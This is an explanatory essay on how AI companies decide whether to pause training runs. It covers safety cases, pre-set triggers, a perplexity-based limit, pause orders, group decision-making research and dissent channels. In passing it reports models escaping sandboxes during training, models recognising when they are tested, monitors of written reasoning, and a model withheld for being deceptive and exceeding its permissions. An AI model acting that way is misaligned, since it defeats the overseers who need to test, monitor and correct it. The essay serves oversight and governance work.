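OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue a training run, since a reviewer can withhold approval just because they are unsure about its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run will not harm anyone outside the company". The training team divides the claim into smaller ones that it can test. The team might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if the model tried, and that somebody would then stop the run in time. Each part needs its own evidence. To test whether a model can reach the internet, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

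The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also call for developers to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds at which this recognition would block the run. Developers would hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

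The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A release would need its own safety case, because a safety case applies only to a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

thezvi thinks that OpenAI's list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is that the method relies on listing the risks, which does not help with a risk that nobody has thought of. He also wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards prevent it. NASA's experience supports him on this, because each O-ring that was damaged but still held was a warning of the same kind.

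A safety case can also become a formality, as it has in older industries. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. OpenAI's written dissent is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if the dissenter has enough time and skill to find the weak point.

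### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges the organisation to act when it is met. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. In its example, X is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is protection that stops consumers from easily getting such help.

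People can agree on a trigger for pausing without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. A researcher who expects the trigger next year and a product manager who never expects it can sign the same commitment, because the manager doesn't expect to have to pause. If the trigger does occur, an executive who wants to continue has to break or rewrite the commitment where colleagues can see it, rather than just win an argument against pausing.

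Thiokol's engineers had no such help. When they proposed the 53°F limit, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that they were inventing a launch criterion the night before the launch. A limit agreed a year earlier would have been much harder for him to dismiss.

But triggers can fail too if they are vague, because people still have to have the whole argument about pausing when the decision is due. For example, Amodei promised to stop if AI could not be built safely, but, as thezvi points out, he does not explain how he would find this out. A useful trigger specifies the test, the score that would lead to a pause, and who reads the result.

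A precise trigger can also become useless as models improve. If three successive models score 94%, 97% and 98% on a test, the scores no longer show whether the third is slightly or vastly more capable than the second. The test may also measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) warned in July that most tests of whether AI can do AI research either give no human score for comparison or give one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. It added that agents might solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods used at the frontier. A trigger based on such a test could fire too early, and staff who had seen one false alarm would be quicker to dismiss the next.

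Executives could still raise the threshold for a pause just as a model is about to reach it. Companies need some freedom to revise their policies, and the early policies that METR compared all allowed for updates as understanding of the risks improved. A simple way to guard against last-minute changes is to keep the old threshold for any model already in training.

### Pachocki's perplexity limit

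On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, to try to create a trigger that would still work as models became more capable.

To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

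A model's perplexity is *e* raised to its log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores that OpenAI released, which come from its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been setting. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally likely options to only 2.1, so small changes in the score can accompany large changes in what models can do.

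If companies set the first limit at 0.70, a developer would have to stop improving its base model at that score until it reached the monitoring milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders later also proposed making monitoring the main condition for passing the first limit, because they find monitoring harder as models become more capable.

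Prediction error has an advantage over a test of, say, hacking ability, because developers can follow it while a model is still learning. They often discover abilities like hacking only after training. The measure would also work no matter how much of the research AI does itself. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Pachocki thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and that these might then outpace advances in safety.

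Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores would be hard to compare even without the token problem that Davidmanheim raised. A very capable model trained on little code could still score badly on a test made of code. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Google DeepMind researchers make the related point in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

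Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the error that a model could still remove. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only an eighth. A limit that looks cautious could therefore permit a very large jump.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stop at the agreed score and then use reinforcement learning to make the same base model far more capable. The training incidents that led OpenAI to pause in 2026 arose during reinforcement learning, so a perplexity limit alone would probably not have prevented them. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover this stage, and he has not said what they should be.

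Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. PYMNTS also notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. His proposal is a promising way to measure progress, but it cannot yet serve as a trigger because it lacks a limit and a test for when monitoring is good enough.

### What a pause order should contain

When a trigger fires or a reviewer objects, someone has to write an order saying which work must stop. If the order is vague, one team may continue work that another team thinks is forbidden. The table shows how a company might fill in an order after a model escaped its sandbox during training.

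| Part of the order | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What stops and what may continue | Reinforcement learning with tools stops for this model and its copies; safety tests without internet access continue |
| Duration | How long the stop lasts without a new decision | Until reviewers lift it; it does not lapse |
| Restart criteria | The evidence needed to resume | No escape in 500 attempts; staff halt three surprise drills within ten minutes each |
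| Owner | Who enforces the stop and gathers the evidence | The head of safety, who does not run the project |
| Date of review | When named people must decide again | 14 days after the order |

A pause can easily be too narrow in scope, because the paused model may already have produced training data for another model or graded its answers. 卜 reports that OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track such uses so that they can undo the effects.

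Restart criteria work better with numbers. If 500 independent escape attempts all fail, the true success rate is very likely below 0.6%, and reviewers can argue about whether that is low enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause with a clear scope and duration: two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its condition for the largest planned run was looser. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and reviewers could disagree in good faith about whether it had done so.

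A pause with only a fixed duration ends even if nobody has solved the problem. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, a policy that Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes as experimental. The policy has this weakness unless a bad finding during the wait extends it. If a pause has only restart criteria, it can drag on until frustrated staff weaken them. A review date is meant to prevent that by making people either defend the pause or change it openly.

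### The case for executive discretion

Rules can cover only dangers that somebody foresaw. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its permissions. Altman described this as a decision in the normal course of business, according to thezvi. A trigger tied to dangerous capabilities might not have stopped the release, because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. OpenAI's managers could cancel the release without showing that the model had broken a rule.

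An executive can also weigh objections instead of counting them. If four generalists approve a model and the only expert on computer security objects, a majority vote would override the most useful opinion. A good chief executive would ask the expert what the others had missed. One person can act within minutes, and the board knows whom to blame for a bad decision. Members of a panel share the blame, so each may be less careful.

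Discretion is much harder to defend when the executive uses it to continue. The person making the exception usually has the most to gain from it, and Thiokol's managers were also using their judgement when they overruled their engineers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model but worries that the choice belonged to a private company. The same discretion would have allowed its executives to release the model.

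Executives should therefore be able to stop a project even if no trigger has fired, but they should not be able to continue one on their own authority after a trigger has fired. They might occasionally have good reason to continue, for example if the model were helping to repel a cyberattack. In that case, an executive could sign a written exception that expires after a day or two, and send it to the board's safety committee before work resumes.

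## What do experiments say about running the debate itself?

Reviewers usually discuss a training run before they vote on it, and the discussion can worsen their judgement as well as improve it. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s, mostly by giving small groups a problem with a known best answer and varying how they discuss it.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the best-known explanation, groupthink, in 1972. Members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, treat silence as consent and pressure anyone who objects. Janis thought the danger was greatest when a group had little contact with outsiders and its leader made a preference clear early. His examples included the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

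Later tests support only part of Janis's theory. He worked backwards from decisions whose results he already knew, which makes symptoms easy to find. In 1977, Matie Flowers tested the idea on teams of students. Teams whose leader encouraged discussion and held back their own opinion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but how close-knit the team was made no difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for Janis's full list of causes and symptoms.

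Familiarity among group members can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues that nobody else had. A company therefore has little reason to break up a safety committee just because its members get on well, and more reason to worry about a chief executive who opens the meeting by saying that the run should continue.

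### Hidden profiles

A group can also fail without any pressure to agree. In a hidden profile, the best option looks poor to each member but good once the members combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985) created one in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, where groups of four students chose between three invented candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read about all eight of the best candidate's good points. In the others, each member read about only two, but the four members together had all eight.

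Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups whose information was scattered among members. Discussion did not help the groups with scattered information, even though Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different facts. When the scattered facts all favoured the same weaker candidate, support for that candidate rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterward.

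Facts that several people know come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each person independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that three people know has about a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned a much larger share of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. When the facts needed to identify the best answer were split among members, a setup called a hidden profile, groups were about eight times less likely to find that answer than when every member had all the facts.

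The same thing could happen when three people at an AI company are deciding whether to continue a training run. Suppose they all know that the model has passed its behaviour tests and that the monitor has recorded no escape attempts. Each also knows one thing that the others don't.

| Person | What only this person knows |
|---|---|
| Safety researcher | The model often recognises when someone is testing it |
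| Security engineer | The monitor was offline for part of last week |
| Product manager | The main customer has postponed its launch, so a delay would cost little |

Each person has two reasons to continue and one to pause, so all three would probably vote to continue. Together they have three reasons to pause, and two of those undermine the reasons to continue, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, and an offline monitor cannot record an escape attempt. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning their reason to pause, all three reasons come up less than 3% of the time. The product manager might not realise that the customer's new date matters to a safety meeting.

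More discussion helps only if it brings out these facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if every relevant fact came out, because people discount facts that conflict with their first preference. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that groups need to improve how they process information as well as how they discuss it. They had found in 2010 that people pay less attention to the facts if they first learn what their colleagues prefer. A chair can act on this by asking what people know before asking what they want to do.

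### Devil's advocates and dialectical inquiry

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposal. The written dissent that OpenAI requires for a safety case is an example. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans. If the proposal is to continue a run, a devil's advocate looks for flaws in the argument, while the second subgroup in dialectical inquiry has to explain what the company should do instead.

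In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the two methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Expert judges rated the recommendations from both methods above those from consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers whose careers were advancing quickly. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus but lower acceptance of them, and neither method beat the other. Practice improved the decisions and reduced the time they took, so a company that first uses a devil's advocate in a crisis should expect less benefit than one that has practiced. *The utilization of individual capabilities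 in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method outperformed the average of their own members, whereas consensus groups did not.

Devil's advocacy has a better experimental record than dialectical inquiry. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than taking an expert's advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more options and chose better ones than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, whereas case and field studies in organisations support dialectical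 inquiry. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but most used students. Devil's advocacy also takes less work, because the opponent does not have to write a second plan.

These methods also help with hidden profiles, within limits. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that a formal advocacy procedure made groups discuss more information than free discussion did. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. It warns that the benefit may shrink when the facts are more strongly stacked against the best option. The personal conflict matters for an AI company because its staff would need to carry out a pause carefully.

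### People who really disagree

An assigned opponent may argue less persuasively than someone who believes the objection. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone openly played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better ideas. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people feel they have dealt with an objection once they have heard someone role-play it. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so they do not show how often a dissenter prevents a bad decision.

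A study of employees and managers by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) supports her. Groups searched for information in a less one-sided way when their members really disagreed, and a devil's advocate had a weaker effect. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about hiring. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, and better still if someone had.

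Stasser and Titus found that groups did no better when their members disagreed over two weaker candidates. However, all seven groups that chose the best candidate despite scattered information had at least two members who favoured that candidate from the start. One sincere doubter may therefore not be enough, but a doubter with an ally might do much better.

OpenAI could apply this by assigning the dissent report to an employee who already doubts the training run, rather than to whoever is free. That employee would need protection from retaliation. If everyone supports the run, an assigned critic is still better than none. But a permanent critic can lose influence. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, cites James Thomson's account of how officials "domesticated" the devil's advocates on Vietnam. Colleagues listened politely to a doubter, felt they had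 considered the other side, and continued as before.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. He wrote that research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had shown that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure consultants still repeat.

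In a 1989 study, Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when they treated the event as certain, but moving it from the future to the past made little difference. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct, so the longer lists may or may not include the real danger.

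Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method more directly in 2010. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than alternatives such as listing pros and cons. This is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not show that their lower confidence was more accurate.

A premortem takes less than an hour, so even weak evidence may justify one. It could also help with a hidden profile. If the chair in the earlier example asked everyone to explain how the model had escaped, the security engineer would have an obvious reason to write about the offline monitor.

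### Private estimates, Delphi rounds and markets

Reviewers can also write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. In an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked factual questions and let some of the students see other people's answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but as a group they became no more accurate. A committee that reaches agreement this way may mistake it for agreement between independent opinions.

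The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps estimates private for longer. Each expert answers alone, a coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Five reviewers might first put the chance of a sandbox escape at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 30%. Averaging these gives 8%, but the coordinator can circulate the reason behind the 30%. The others should move toward 30% if the reason is that the monitor was offline, but the reviewer who gave that estimate should lower it if it came from misreading a log.

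In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than the average of separate individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how a panel of specialists would judge a new model.

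An internal forecasting market lets employees bet on questions such as "Will this model pass its security review by 1 March?" The price serves as the group's estimate. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than experts' forecasts. Traders at Google were too optimistic about their own company, though less so as they gained experience. Their study is the best evidence here from employees forecasting matters that affected their employer.

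A market is less suitable for deciding whether to pause. If a high price on "Will this run cause a serious incident?" leads the company to stop the run, nobody learns whether the price was right. Traders who expect a pause also have less reason to bet on an incident. The company could cancel all bets if it stops the run, so that the price reflects the estimated risk of continuing. No design would allow a useful bet on a catastrophe after which nobody could collect. A publicly traded company would also have to stop staff from using the market's prices to trade its shares.

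### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, designed multiple advocacy, a way to organise the whole debate. The leader makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, gives weaker advocates enough resources to compete, and looks for faults in the process before choosing. George identified nine such faults. He drew on American presidents' foreign-policy decisions about whether to commit forces, intervene or escalate.

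A neutral "custodian" manages the debate. George gave this job to the president's national security adviser, who should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions. By that standard, OpenAI's head of safety could not be the custodian of a debate about a training run while also having a veto over the run.

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* counts access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies outside the government as resources, along with staff and money. In an AI company, the research team might have fifty engineers and the chief executive's attention, while only two people argue for a pause. A custodian could lend those two people analysts and computing time, and give them as much time to speak as the research team.

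Leaders can spoil such a debate by revealing their opinion too soon. Janis advised them to withhold it at first, and Flowers's experiment supports this advice. John F. Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis to avoid swaying the discussion. Under multiple advocacy, the leader still makes the final decision.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but hardly explained how its holder would get enough influence to perform it. Destler also argued that officials can change a policy when they carry it out, so a balanced debate does not determine the outcome. A third objection was that a president who chooses between recommendations also chooses between advisers, and may hesitate to overrule a senior official whose pride is at stake. An AI company's chief executive might similarly go along with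 a head of research who would otherwise resign.

George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, replied that multiple advocacy had helped restrain questionable choices in several cases, including the Laos crisis of 1961. He also complained that Destler had not addressed the drawbacks of the existing system, which concentrated control in the White House. His reply meets the objection that the method is impractical, but it leaves open the question of the custodian's influence. Daalder and Destler (2019), in *In the Shadow of the Oval Office*, note that no American law provides for the national security adviser's post and that its holders answer only to the president. The White House Transition Project (2024) still treats acting as an honest broker as one of the adviser's main duties, though one that conflicts with arguing for policies. A company's custodian would be in a similar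 position unless the board appointed them.

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested the method on four decisions from Jimmy Carter's presidency. He found its principles sound, but the method did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. The custodian could then improve the debate by joining it, which George's rule forbids. But this can go too far, and in *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990), Moens describes how Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate. Moens blames the method's collapse on a custodian who stopped letting information and arguments flow freely.

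Thirty years after George's proposal, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) concluded that such practices had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors. It added that governments had applied them unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, Mintz and Wayne describe how too many conflicting views in a group can lead to confusion and leaks.

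### From students to AI companies

Experimenters usually decide in advance which answer is best. In a real debate about a pause, people may not know the best answer even afterward, because a run that ends safely may have done so by luck. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* also notes that laboratory groups generally receive more information than they would in real life.

Fjermestad points out that the experiments also mostly lack leaders. George made a similar criticism of a 1965 study by Joseph Bower, who simulated 58 budget committees with Harvard MBA students. Bower tested unanimity and majority rule, but not the arrangement most governments and most AI companies use, in which a leader listens to the debate and then decides. Students in a group of strangers also lack one reason employees may have to stay silent, which is fear of the chief executive.

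Some of the findings carry over to professionals. In 1996, James Larson and colleagues gave the members of 24 teams of doctors and medical students partly different information about the same patients. The teams discussed shared facts earlier and more than facts only one member knew, so expertise and a serious subject did not remove the bias. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied two samples of real top management teams and found that conflict affected the quality and acceptance of their decisions in contradictory ways, much as it had among Schweiger's students.

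High stakes could make people prepare better, but they also give people reasons to hide things. The students left out facts because they forgot them or saw no reason to mention them. A manager who owns shares whose value depends on a launch might leave out bad news deliberately, and he could still withhold it in a premortem. A company needs reviewers who can read the logs themselves to find what he left out.

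No AI company appears to have published a test of any of these methods on its own decisions since 2025. OpenAI introduced written dissent only in its September 2026 guidelines and has not reported whether it catches more flaws than ordinary review. The company could compare two methods by giving half of a set of deliberately flawed safety cases to an assigned critic and half to a sincere doubter. If one method caught 50% of the flaws and the other 70%, it would need about 93 cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company trains that many frontier models, but OpenAI requires a safety case for every research job that uses an agent, so it may have enough material.

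## How should dissent be raised, protected and answered?

An employee who thinks a training run should stop may have no seat on the panel that reviews it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty stops people from leaving straight away and gives them a reason to speak up, although a loyal employee may also wait and say nothing.

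Hirschman developed the idea while studying Nigeria's railways. Customers who cared about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most. The same can happen at an AI company. Suppose 5 of the 20 researchers on a team think the next model is too dangerous to train. If 4 of them resign, the share of the team with that view falls from 25% to about 6%, and executives who ask for the team's opinion will hear little disagreement.

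Managers learn most when employees speak up, because employees can then explain what is wrong. But managers can more easily ignore a complaint from someone who can't afford to leave, for example because quitting would mean losing valuable shares. Hirschman thought speaking up worked best when people could also threaten to leave, and OpenAI's staff made that threat in November 2023. Some employees resign and explain why in public. Others speak publicly but stay, as the signers of the 2026 pacing petition did.

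A dissent channel is a formal way to object to a decision, with a guaranteed reply and a ban on retaliation. It is meant to make objecting easier, so that people don't have to choose between staying silent and resigning. American government agencies have had such channels for decades.

### Three government channels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has run a Differing Professional Opinions programme since 1980. If an employee disagrees with the agency's position on a safety question and can't settle the matter informally, they can file a written opinion. A senior manager appoints a small panel, which normally includes someone the employee suggested. The panel interviews the employee and writes a report, and the manager gives a written decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive. The NRC publishes a summary of the case, and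 its rules forbid retaliation.

Employees file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. In July 2013, Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The panel may well have been right, but Peck waited 14 months for a final answer while the reactors kept running. In 2016, seven NRC engineers went outside the programme and petitioned the agency as private citizens because they were worried about an electrical weakness in almost all American reactors. In staff surveys, many employees have said they expect a formal objection to harm their careers, despite the ban on retaliation.

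The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. A diplomat sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, which passes it to the secretary and other senior officials. The department's rules call for an acknowledgement within two working days and a substantive reply within 30 to 60. They also forbid retaliation. But there is no independent panel or appeal, and the reply often comes from the people who made the policy.

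By one count, diplomats sent 123 messages in the channel's first 40 years, about three a year. In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and in 2017 about 1,000 used it to object to President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. Neither message reversed the policy, and both leaked. The White House press secretary said the 2017 signers should "either get with the program or they can go", which undermined the promise of no retaliation.

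A slow reply can also make a correct warning useless. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell 23 working days later, before even the shorter deadline for a reply had passed. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he had read and answered the message, so the department beat its deadline. It still didn't evacuate people fast enough.

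NASA's system gives dissenters a more powerful ally. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers dropped the requests. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for a project's cost or schedule.

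NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can record a formal dissent. The project manager and the relevant technical authority try to agree on the facts, then take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the head of NASA.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their objections and launched anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which might have been luck. But the objections had reached the person making the decision before the launch, unlike those of the Challenger engineers in 1986. An AI company that overruled a similar warning might have no such fallback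 if the warning proved right.

Formal authority has not ensured that people listen. NASA's 2026 report on the troubled 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making. Some staff told investigators that colleagues had dismissed unwelcome technical opinions.

### What AI companies promise

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and its documents let it cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken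 back anyone's vested shares. But former employees could have kept quiet for fear of losing their shares even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, and few people would have known who had done so.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it told those former employees that they were free to raise safety concerns. Its scaling policy then promised that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed.

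In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

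OpenAI and Anthropic have since published reporting policies. OpenAI's gives employees several people to approach and an anonymous hotline, and states that they may report to government agencies. Anthropic's scaling policy let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to the board.

These policies help an employee who has seen somebody break a rule much more than one who thinks the rule is too weak or the company is moving too fast. For an ordinary disagreement, the NRC offers a panel that the employee helps choose, a written decision and an appeal. Neither policy appears to offer these. OpenAI's safety-case procedure requires the training team to answer the assigned dissenter, but an engineer on another team who spots a flaw has no similar right to an answer. The companies also do not regularly publish how many concerns staff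 raise and what happens to those concerns.

Without that record, outsiders can't easily judge disputes about retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will notice. This is plausible whichever account is true, because colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't see the evidence either.

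### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not claim that the companies' safety work was fake, only that it was inadequate for the pressure they were under. Researchers saw the dangers and continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

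He was more generous to Anthropic in interviews. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify continuing. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. These statements are consistent, since a company can be more responsible than its rival and still not responsible enough. But they mean his evidence is about the incentives at both companies, not any particular misconduct.

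Jacob Coxon's resignation exposes a weakness in channels built for reporting violations, since he had no violation to report. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. The public reacted because someone who had quit was describing those beliefs.

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Another current employee also agreed in public, and neither company immediately commented, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). At least one senior person could therefore say this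 openly while still working there, though a junior engineer might not feel equally safe doing so.

Critics soon accused Coxon of staging the resignation. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a conservative account, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive feature ready, and that three well-known advocates of AI safety reposted his message within 15 minutes. It adds that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation whose main donor funds campaigns for AI regulation. David Sacks claimed that someone he knew saw the *Journal* article 18 minutes before Coxon's post. Nobody can now check this because the newspaper has updated the page, according to L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*

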